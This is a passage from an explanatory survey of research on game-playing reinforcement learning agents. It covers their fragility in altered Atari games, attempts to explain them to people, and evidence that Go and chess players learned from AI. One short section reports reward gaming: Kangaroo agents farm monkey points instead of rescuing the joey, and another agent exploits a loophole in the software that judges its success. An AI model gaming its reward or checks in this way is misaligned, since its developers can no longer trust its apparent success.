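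*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reported a similar result earlier. Some Pong agents often scored the full 21 points against an opponent that always followed the ball, but did no better than random moves against a person or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time. Greydanus and colleagues had suspected from saliency maps that their own Pong agent was overfitted to one opponent, and these experiments confirm that other Pong agents have this problem.

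### Making the games easier

Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to many Atari games, mostly ones that should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They also had 128 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play an altered version for 15. The table compares the people's average scores with those of agents trained with PPO and IMPALA.

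| Game and change | PPO, before → after | IMPALA, before → after | People, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player's character turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
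| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road. Stopping the cars makes this trivial, but the PPO agent's score fell by about three quarters. The IMPALA agent coped well with the changes to Freeway and Pong, but it lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

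The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The human players all played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They were also beginners with little skill to lose. After its performance collapsed in Pong, the PPO agent was still about as good as they had been in the normal game. The study shows that the agents' skill is fragile, but it doesn't show that expert players would keep all of theirs.

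The effect of a change also varies between agents trained with the same algorithm. Beylier and colleagues found that recolouring the bricks in Breakout ruined the performance of their DQN agents but not their PPO agents. When Blüml and colleagues turned the bricks red, the scores of both PPO (391 to 413) and DQN (123 to 144) held up. One agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that others trained with the same algorithm will fail.

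### Knowing a flaw in the game

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor punching monkeys, because this earns more points in total than the rescue. When the monkeys disappear, the agents score zero, because they have learned how to earn points from monkeys but not how to rescue the joey. After the team added a reward for moving towards the joey, their agent completed the level.

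An agent can also exploit a flaw in the software that judges its success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their developers had not expected. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear to have succeeded at its task. The agent had found a loophole that its developers had missed, though its odd behaviour alone might suggest that it didn't understand the game.

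An agent's surprising behaviour sometimes makes use of a real feature of the game. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot learned to cast certain spells from where its opponent couldn't see it. After Sumail pointed this out, the developers discovered that a spell cast out of sight doesn't add a charge to the opponent's Magic Wand.

Researchers can test whether an agent relies on a suspected flaw in the game by fixing the flaw and leaving the rest of the game unchanged. If the agent's behaviour then stops working, the agent was relying on the flaw. A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle has a different problem, because it fails even though the rules and scoring are unchanged.

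### The reply that people fail too

People also do badly in situations they have not practised, so some of these failures are weak evidence against the agents. The best human teams lose far more than 1% of their matches, so OpenAI Five's 42 defeats do not count for much. The agent also coped with one large change. It had trained only with copies of itself, but OpenAI found that it could play alongside human teammates without further training. AlphaStar's single live defeat would also be ordinary for a human, and an early Magic Wand might have surprised a professional once.

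The reply is less convincing when the same trick keeps working. A person who lost a tower to a crowd of stolen soldiers would probably guard against it in the next game. The one-on-one bot couldn't, because its network didn't change between games. OpenAI had to find each weakness and retrain it.

Greater difficulty may explain some of the PPO agent's decline in the altered version of Ms. Pac-Man. People also got worse in the new maze, possibly because they were tired or had memorised safe routes. But after subtracting the score from random play, people lost 37% of their performance, while the agent lost 98%. Greater difficulty doesn't explain the failures in the altered versions of Pong and Freeway, where people improved.

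A better defence of the agents is that people already know how balls and traffic behave, whereas an agent has seen only one version of one game. In ordinary Pong, an agent isn't penalised for following the wrong paddle. This explains why the agents learned so narrowly and suggests that more varied practice should help. Witty and colleagues found some support for this in Amidar. When they began each training game with 50 random moves, the agent earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games. Training for longer made it slightly worse at them.

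## What people have learned from the agents

People who study a game-playing agent may learn to predict what it will do next, to explain why it does it, or to play the game better themselves. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, the two games testers who learned to predict the Capture the Flag agents' routes on one fixed map still lost most of their matches on random maps. Emily Jones, who raced against Gran Turismo Sophy, could see exactly which lines it took through the corners. But she said she would never attempt them in a race, according to Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022).

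Controlled experiments have mainly tested prediction. The evidence that skilled players improved comes mostly from interviews, anecdotes and commentary.

### Predicting a StarCraft II agent

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their agent, unlike AlphaStar, played a much simplified version of StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponent and had only four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking.

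The explanations come from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Supply depots, for example, make a larger army possible, and a larger army destroys more of the enemy's units and buildings. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers draw the arrows by hand and label each one with the action that produces the effect.
2. While the agent trains, fitted equations learn from its games how much each action changes the quantities in the graph.
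3. If someone asks why the agent took an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. It reports the first and last links and leaves out those in between.
4. If someone asks why the agent did not take a different action, the program compares the two paths and reports where they differ.

If the agent builds a supply depot and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks, the program answers that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

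The team recruited 120 people online and put 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent, and those in the groups with explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none. The last column below comes from a second scoring in which "I don't know" also earned nothing.

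| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the video | 8.53 | 53% |
| Which quantity an action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 56% |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 | 63% |
| Simple causal graph | 10.90 | 68% |

People who saw only the video scored barely above 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. The simple graph raised the score by 2.4 points over no explanation (p = 0.006, plausible range 0.5 to 4.3). The detailed graph, which broke the actions into smaller steps, was not reliably better than no explanation. Participants rated their experience of StarCraft II at 2 out of 5 on average, so the result applies mostly to beginners.

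The fitted equations behind these explanations describe how the game responds to actions, not how the agent chooses among them. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the explanations therefore show why an action makes sense in the game, but not why the agent picked it. The prediction scores don't reveal this weakness, because people might predict a competent agent fairly well just from knowing which actions make sense.

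The follow-up used a small decision tree that learned to copy the agent's choices. Its explanations also included the later action that the current one makes possible, for example that the agent trains marines in order to attack. In a preliminary study, 30 people had written 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour, and they often mentioned what it would do later.

Ninety people then tried three scenarios built with StarCraft II, each with a different kind of explanation. The table shows the share of correct answers. Random guessing among the three available actions would be right a third of the time.

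| Scenario | Video only | Causal graph | Decision tree, graph and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a base and destroy the enemy's | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Find and rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Help the agent to build a special unit | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations worked better than the video alone in all three scenarios, but they were reliably better than the older causal explanations only in the third, where participants had to say what they themselves would do next to help the agent. This is the closest either study comes to testing whether people act better. However, the task was to complete a series of buildings in order, and participants could learn that order almost directly from explanations that name the next step.

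### Explaining the agent

Researchers have been much less thorough in measuring how well people can explain an agent. Madumal and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanations on a five-point scale. People who saw the simple causal graph were more likely than those who saw only the video to say that they had received enough detail. They also predicted what the agent would do better, but they did not report understanding it significantly better, and their trust in it did not differ significantly.

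The 240 written explanations could have been a more direct test. The researchers counted how often the explanations mentioned goals, causes or future actions, but did not report how many were correct.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) tried a method of this kind with experienced players. Their agent played MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, on a 16 × 16 grid. Experts first choose quantities that matter, such as the number of each type of unit. For every pair of quantities, a statistical model then estimates how raising one would affect the other if everything else stayed the same. The program builds a graph from these estimates, drawing an arrow between two quantities if the 95% range of the estimates lies entirely above or below zero.

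The eight participants each had more than seven years' experience with strategy games and had played them for over 1,000 hours on average. They predicted how games would develop, answering some questions with a causal graph and others without one. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier moments and see SHAP scores for the agent's inputs. They answered all eight questions correctly with the graph and four of eight without it.

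The difference is large, but the sample is very small. If each participant answered one question of each kind, four did better with the graph and four did equally well with and without it. Even if the graph were useless, all four differences would be in the same direction one time in eight. One of the published questions also asks which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, which is the sort of relationship the arrows show. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

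Participants rated the graphs for particular moments an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent, but they did not rate the SHAP scores for comparison. One participant was confused by two arrows indicating that the agent's Heavy and Ranged units reduced each other's numbers, but accepted them as a trade-off in what the agent could produce after the experimenter helped. In the team's overall graph, these arrows disappeared when the researchers raised their threshold from 95% to 99%. People can therefore find an explanation convincing even when the evidence for it is fairly weak.

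A better test would ask people to explain a decision and predict what the agent would do if the supposed reason were absent. The experimenter would then change the game accordingly and run the agent to check the prediction. This would still test only an explanation of the agent's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues say their graphs do not recover.

### Dota 2: a borrowed trick and early buybacks

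The clearest case of a player using something learned from a Dota 2 agent is a one-on-one match in August 2017 between one of OpenAI's testers, a semi-professional, and the top professional Arteezy. Arteezy was ahead for the whole game, but the tester surprised him with a strategy learned from the bot. The strategy was not new to human play, as Arteezy said afterwards that it was uncommon but that another player, Paparazi, had used it against him once.

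In May 2017, another tester, rated near the bottom 15% of players, said he was improving faster than OpenAI's bot, which beat him about a month later. Testers who played alongside OpenAI Five in 2019 also told OpenAI they had learned from it. But anyone who plays a game for weeks is likely to improve, and OpenAI did not compare its testers with people who practised without the bots.

After OpenAI Five beat OG, the statistics site Dotabuff (2019) asked what people might copy. Its article found that the agent had mostly arrived at the strategies people had developed over 15 years. It also picked out three differences:

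- **Moving between lanes.** Early in a match, human players mostly stay in one of the three lanes that connect the bases. The agent's heroes often switched lanes to outnumber an opponent.
- **Sharing resources.** Human teams give most of the gold to one or two heroes. The agent spread gold and experience more evenly.
- **Early buybacks.** A player whose hero dies can pay gold to bring it back at once. People usually save this for emergencies, but the agent did it routinely from about the time its heroes reached level nine.

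A professional team called CDEC had already used a similar approach to lanes in 2015. The buybacks were more surprising. Dotabuff argued that they kept the agent ahead in experience and let it fight with a full team. Irpan agreed that the buybacks might have value but thought the agent might also just be playing strangely.

The agent's reward design suggests caution about its early buybacks and even sharing of gold. Berner and colleagues rewarded the agent for every unit of gold it gained and did not deduct any reward when it spent gold. A buyback therefore did not directly reduce the agent's reward, and it let the hero return to the game sooner and earn more. The reward was also the same whichever hero collected the gold, which may have encouraged the even sharing. The agent was also rewarded for winning, so it still had a reason to avoid wasteful buybacks. OpenAI could have measured the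 value of early buybacks by blocking them in half of a large set of games and comparing the win rates.

The network chose its own buybacks, but scripts controlled some of the agent's other behavior. One reader of the Dotabuff article praised the order in which the agent's hero Viper learned abilities and recommended its priorities to other players, but that order came from a script that people had written. In a 2019 Reddit question session hosted by OpenAI team member nadipity, a player asked why the agent sometimes placed four wards, which reveal part of the map, on the same spot. The team suspected that it was freeing item slots for something better. Scripts bought the agent's wards, but a human player could avoid the problem by buying fewer.

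The session also gave players some evidence about Dota 2 itself. Human teams win more often on the Radiant side of the map, and some players blame the camera angle. OpenAI Five doesn't see the game through a camera, yet when two copies played each other with random heroes, the Radiant copy won about 55% of games. The camera angle is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Domain-Level Explainability* (2020) quotes one of the world's best players, who lost to OpenAI Five, as asking "why aren't we doing that?" about the agent's early buybacks. It is unknown whether professionals then started buying back early. A researcher could count early buybacks in professional matches before and after April 2019 and check whether they helped teams win.

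### StarCraft II: the surplus workers

AlphaStar's most discussed habit was to build more workers than a base can use efficiently. The extra workers may serve as insurance against raids, since the base can lose some and still gather resources at full speed. After the January 2019 games, players debated online whether professionals should copy this.

Almost no professional StarCraft II players seem to have built surplus workers as protection against raids. At the end of 2020, a forum commenter looked back at 1,003 games in the GSL, a leading professional league in South Korea, and knew of none in which a player had done this. Players had sometimes built too many workers for other reasons, such as being trapped in their base.

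The commenter concluded that professionals thought AlphaStar was wrong. That is possible, because extra workers cost money that could buy soldiers. But the count relies on one person's knowledge of the games, and it doesn't separate players who tested the idea and rejected it from players who never tried it. AlphaStar may also have needed the extra workers more than people do. Observers thought it was weaker at scouting than at other parts of the game, and a player who sees a raid coming can defend against it while spending less.

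*SC2EGSet* (2022) provides the replays needed for a proper count. They come from major tournaments between 2016 and 2022, and AlphaStar played its first public games in January 2019. A researcher could compare how many workers players had at the same point in games before and after that date, and test whether players with surplus workers lost less to raids.

### Gran Turismo and Atari

Takuma Miyazono, a champion driver who finished behind two copies of Sophy in October 2021, said he had "learned a lot" from it. In an NPR report carried by GPB, he said Sophy drove in ways he and other drivers would never have thought of, but which made sense once he saw them.

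Jones thought she could probably drive Sophy's lines once, but that they were too difficult to risk in a race. The harder part may be repeating a line that leaves almost no room for error, lap after lap and with other cars nearby. The difficulty may not come from reaction time, because versions of Sophy that received information up to a quarter of a second late still beat the best human lap on one track.

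The drivers' statements are good evidence that they noticed something new, but not that anyone became faster. Lap times would make that easy to measure.

Atari provides even less evidence that people have learned from agents. The 31 students who looked at saliency maps for Breakout were judging which agent had the better strategy, not learning to play. Human world records exist for many Atari games, so a researcher could check whether any player has broken one with a technique that an agent used first.

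### How professional Go changed

The board game Go provides evidence that these video games lack. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and superhuman programs became publicly available in 2017.

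The researchers judged the moves with KataGo, another superhuman program. For each position, they compared the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A smaller gap means a better decision. They then compared each player's typical decision quality across the years, so that changes in who was playing would not distort the trend. Decision quality had improved little in 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17.

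They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their records. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that becomes new at the tenth move scores 50. After the programs appeared, novel moves began to come earlier, even though they should come later over time as the store of known sequences grows.

A regression connects the two trends:

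quality = 0.60 × A − 0.61 × N + 0.52 × A × N + adjustments for the player and the stage of the game

Before superhuman AI appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.09 points, as ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.1.

Go players probably learned something from the programs that they could apply to new positions, because memorising the programs' moves can't account for all of their improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the improvement remained when they removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves.

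Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals from before and after the first public release of a Go program, and also found that play improved significantly.

Both studies compare periods of time, and neither randomly assigned players to use a program, so something else that changed in 2016 or 2017 could have contributed. KataGo may also give higher ratings to the style of the programs players were learning from. But it is much stronger than any person, so its evaluations are a reasonable guide to good play. Few other causes would explain such a sudden change after decades of little progress.

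### What a similar study of a video game would need

No comparable study of a video game appears to exist. The table shows what researchers would have to work with.

| Game | Record of skilled play | Players' access to the agent | Possible measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Professional games since 1950 | Superhuman programs from 2017 | KataGo's estimates |
| Dota 2 | Match replays | Public games for four days in 2019 | OpenAI Five's estimates, if OpenAI shared them |
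| StarCraft II | Tournament replays, 2016–2022 | Published replays and anonymous online games | AlphaStar's estimates, if DeepMind shared them |
| Gran Turismo | Lap times and race results | A version in the game since 2023 | Lap time |

An independent measure of quality is important because ordinary ratings only compare players with each other, so if everyone improves equally, nobody's rating changes. For example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reconstructs players' ratings in an online strategy game from 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players. The paper's agent played 1,147 of those games and won 946, which is strong evidence of its skill but doesn't show whether people learned from it. To find out, researchers could use the agent to judge people's moves from before and after its arrival, much as Shin and colleagues used KataGo.

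### Why lessons may not transfer

Go players can copy any move a program makes, but StarCraft players may not be able to copy a strategy that relies on AlphaStar's precise control, which critics faulted. Irpan gives AlphaStar's use of Stalkers as an example. In Dota 2, the agent can calculate exactly how much damage a hero will survive, while people have to estimate it, so a fight that is safe for the agent may be reckless for them.

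The games also change. Dota 2's publisher, Valve, releases new versions, and Berner and colleagues switched the agent to one of them only eight days before the match against OG. A strategy that people learned from the agent in April 2019 might have lost its value a few months later. Updates also complicate before-and-after studies, since players may change how they play because of a new rule rather than an agent.

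Restricted rules also limit what people can learn from the agents. The 17 heroes that OpenAI Five knew can form 6,188 teams of five, while the full set of 117 can form about 168 million. Some readers of the Dotabuff article thought that the agent's constant attacks and equal sharing of gold would fail in the full game, where opponents could choose heroes that defend towers especially well. A member of the OpenAI team also said in nadipity's session that the agent greatly underestimated how well an attack by all five heroes works against people, because it had only played against copies of itself.

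Players also had little opportunity to study the agents. OpenAI did not keep OpenAI Five available after the four public days, partly because every game update would have required more training. N0tail, who played for OG, believed his team would win reliably if it could play 50 games against the agent, but it never had the chance. Scientific American reported that DeepMind began switching AlphaStar's accounts regularly after some players noticed the three it was secretly using. Go players, by contrast, gained access to data on an AI's moves in 2017 and developed new strategies from it, according to the magazine.

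People may still be able to learn from video game agents despite these obstacles, and Gran Turismo would be a good place to test this. Experimenters could randomly assign drivers to practise with either Sophy's lap or the best human lap as a visible guide. As in the study of chess grandmasters, they would test the drivers before and after training, comparing lap times without the guide on the practice track and a new one. Faster laps on the practice track alone would suggest that drivers had memorised a line. If they also became faster on the new track, they would have learned something more general about driving.

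## How the evidence compares with chess

A survey written for a university course in 2022 said that its coverage of video games was broader than its coverage of chess but shallower for each game, because researchers had probed video game agents less thoroughly than chess agents.

The survey's chess section traced how human concepts developed inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games. Its video game section relied mostly on the developers' own papers. It covered the units AlphaStar built before and after reinforcement learning, the ablations of AlphaStar's league, Sophy's rewards and practice opponents, and the heroes OpenAI Five preferred. It left out saliency maps, the Capture the Flag probes and the OpenAI Five decoders, which all existed by then. The survey therefore made the gap between the chess and video game evidence look wider than it was.

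It also wrongly claimed that the first deep reinforcement learning agents for Atari learned from human replays. DQN learned only from its own play. The mistake may have come from the term "experience replay", the technical name for DQN's store of past play.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, AlphaZero uses the network to explore possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. With this search, it is far stronger than any person.

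In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied AlphaZero's neural network without its search. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of the concepts they used came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program (or "engine") that evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as king safety, threats and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

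They fitted a linear probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points during a million training steps. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and penalised large weights so that it had to rely on a small share of the 16,384 numbers in a layer. The results show which concepts the network encodes, in which layer, and when in training it starts encoding them.

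The probe for Stockfish's overall score did badly for AlphaZero's first 16,000 training steps, but from 64,000 steps onwards its R² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts became easier to read starting at about 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Probes for threats did best in the early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may compute threats as an intermediate step and then discard them or store them in a less readable form.

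For comparison, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of real concepts. A second training run gave very similar results. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to detect at any stage.

The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for a capture like this because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for it.

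AlphaZero's opening play developed in the opposite direction from that of humans. It began by trying all first moves about equally and gradually narrowed its choice, whereas early recorded human games mostly open with the same king's pawn move and later ones vary more.

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Their study is broader than the Capture the Flag study, but both studies show what information a network encodes without showing whether the network uses it.

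### New concepts, taught to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar ones by using AlphaZero's search. When AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another, the preferred one may contain more of some concept. The team recorded the network's activity after each move *t* of the preferred line (z⁺ₜ) and the rejected line (z⁻ₜ). They then looked for a set of weights *v*, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

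v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. The team used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and they filtered the resulting concepts in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** An earlier version of AlphaZero studied example positions along with the final version's choices. It then had to choose moves in unseen examples of the same concept. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.
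- **Is it new to people?** The team tested whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four leading grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of puzzles.

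| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then retreated the bishop to a more natural square. The grandmaster had moved it straight to that square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

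Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. Schut and colleagues tested for this in the student program by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less, but they did not run the same check with people.

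They also tested whether concepts affect AlphaZero's play. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme inside the network helped it solve puzzles on that theme. The published test used themes that people had already labelled, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for the new concepts.

### Looking ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an engine built on AlphaZero's design, and anyone can download its networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether one of these networks looks ahead to future moves when the engine's search is switched off. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

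The team chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one, White moves a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates with a rook. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's destination should affect its decision to move the knight. Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability *p* of the correct first move.
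2. Change one detail of the position, such as removing a piece, so that the solution no longer works. Choose a change that hardly affects the weaker network.
3. Run the network on the changed position and copy its activity for one square, in one layer, into the run on the original puzzle.
4. Measure how far this lowers the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)).

In the tenth layer, patching the square where White's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

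The researchers also found a component that passes information from the later move's destination to the first move's destination. It has 4,096 connections between squares. Cutting only the relevant one lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. A probe identified the destination of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

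These interventions show that Leela uses information about a future move and doesn't merely encode it. The study of OpenAI Five's decoders included no such interventions. However, Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play, and only in difficult tactical positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the result to White's third and fourth moves, although the evidence for the fourth was weak. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other.

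Looking ahead does not guarantee the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, stopping at a middle layer gave the correct move, but the final output was wrong. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual.

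However, the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the network's activity to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. A network can compute a good move, give it some weight, and still play something else. The same could be true of a video game agent whose hidden state appears to contain a plan.

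Chess agents can also be fragile. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network rated 2750 in standard chess, a top grandmaster's level. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the network plays closer to amateur level. This resembles the failures of Atari agents in slightly altered games.

Other recent work tries to explain moves to players. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) introduces a method that finds reusable ideas and uses them to explain an engine's moves in ordinary language. The paper also tests whether these ideas distinguish good from bad positions in continuations the method has not seen. Like the causal graphs for StarCraft II, the explanations are not presented as the program's own reasoning.

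### Probes and behavioural tests in Hex

Hex is a board game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 × 9 board. It used both probes and behavioural tests to examine nine concepts at 21 points in training.

One of these concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces. As a control for the probes, the team rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. For the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per concept on which the agent would lose unless it used the concept correctly.

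By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect. But in about a quarter of the tests on "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result, it still filled them. These moves may make no difference when the agent is already winning or losing.

The agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes became more accurate. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it from the search. They did not test whether errors in the network's encoding cause errors in play.

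Similar tests would suit video games. Sophy's slipstream exercises already put it in situations that require a particular skill, so Sony could combine them with probes at different stages of training.

### The four video games beside chess

The table compares the published evidence. The StarCraft II column mainly concerns AlphaStar, and the Dota 2 column concerns OpenAI Five.

| | Chess | StarCraft II | Gran Turismo | Dota 2 | Atari |
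|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts tested inside the network | Well over 100 | None known | None known | Future events, such as attacks on towers | 308 game variables in 22 games |
| Training history | Concepts by layer and training step | Units built and ratings | Lap times and racing skills | Decoder accuracy | Saliency on each object |
| Controls | Raw board, random targets, untrained network | Ablations of training | Ablations of training | No raw-input comparison | Untrained and randomised networks |
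| Interventions | On internal activity | None known | On the camera image | None known | Mostly on the screen or game |
| New concepts found in the network | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lessons tested on people | Four grandmasters, before and after | Beginners predicted a simpler agent | Drivers' reports only | Players' reports only | Students compared two agents |
| Access to the network | Leela public, AlphaZero private | AlphaStar private, TStarBot-X public | Private | Private | Many agents public |

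Chess research is clearly ahead of video game research in intervening on internal activity, finding new concepts and teaching experts. The gap is smaller for experimental controls, which are fairly good in the Atari work. Atari studies have tested how agents cope with altered games in more detail than the chess studies described here.

### Unreleased networks and computing cost

Private networks are an obvious explanation for the gap. In chess, Cruz and Sandmann's team could both build on Jenner and colleagues' work because they had the same network, and Sandmann's team also used the earlier code. Researchers outside OpenAI can't build on each other's work in this way with OpenAI Five because they don't have its network.

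Secrecy explains why outsiders have not checked or extended the work on the most famous video game agents, but not why their developers published so little or why the Atari work is less deep than the chess work. AlphaZero is private too, but DeepMind's researchers studied it themselves, with outside help, and the developers of the video game agents could have done the same. Trained Atari agents have been public since at least 2018, and Tencent published TStarBot-X's network for StarCraft II.

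The amount of training required adds to the problem. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, note that AlphaZero played an estimated 44 million games against itself, which is beyond most research groups. They instead trained small agents on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards and probed them for four concepts. The smaller agent learned to draw almost every game, the correct result on its board, but barely encoded whether it was in check. In the larger agent, probes could detect two of the concepts before training started. Both results support the warnings from the Atari research about what a probe score means.

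Analysing a trained network takes much less computing than training one. Jenner and colleagues' experiments took about a day on a fast graphics processor, Cruz's took two days on a consumer graphics card, and the Hex study took about 24 hours of processor time. OpenAI Five's network has 159 million parameters, about half again as many as Leela's 109 million, so its size would not prevent similar work.

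Creating suitable situations is harder in video games than in chess. A chess position fits on one line of text, and the website Lichess provides millions of puzzles with solutions. A comparable situation in Dota 2 needs ten heroes, their items and a plausible history for each agent's hidden state. Creating one takes computing time and much design work.

### No ready list of concepts

Stockfish gave chess researchers a list of concepts they could compute automatically. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) notes that such engines calculate dozens of features that people can understand, including piece activity and pawn structure. Hammersborg and Strümke say that a concept should ideally be defined in code so that researchers can collect enough examples, but that this may be difficult for complex problems.

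Video games have exact records of simple facts, which researchers used to label the data for their Atari and Capture the Flag probes. Dota 2 has such records too, but it has no standard score for judgements such as which team controls the map or whether an attack is worth the risk. The missing scores are therefore a good explanation for the lack of probes for strategy, but they don't explain well why probes for basic facts are also lacking.

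Some methods can find features that nobody listed in advance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one, sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into features that each stand for one thing. People still have to work out what the features mean, but they can do that after finding them.

Schut and colleagues' method for finding new concepts in AlphaZero's chess play doesn't require a list of human concepts, but it does need a search that records which continuations the agent rejected. OpenAI Five and Sophy don't use search, but MuZero does, so researchers could try to extract new concepts from its Atari play.

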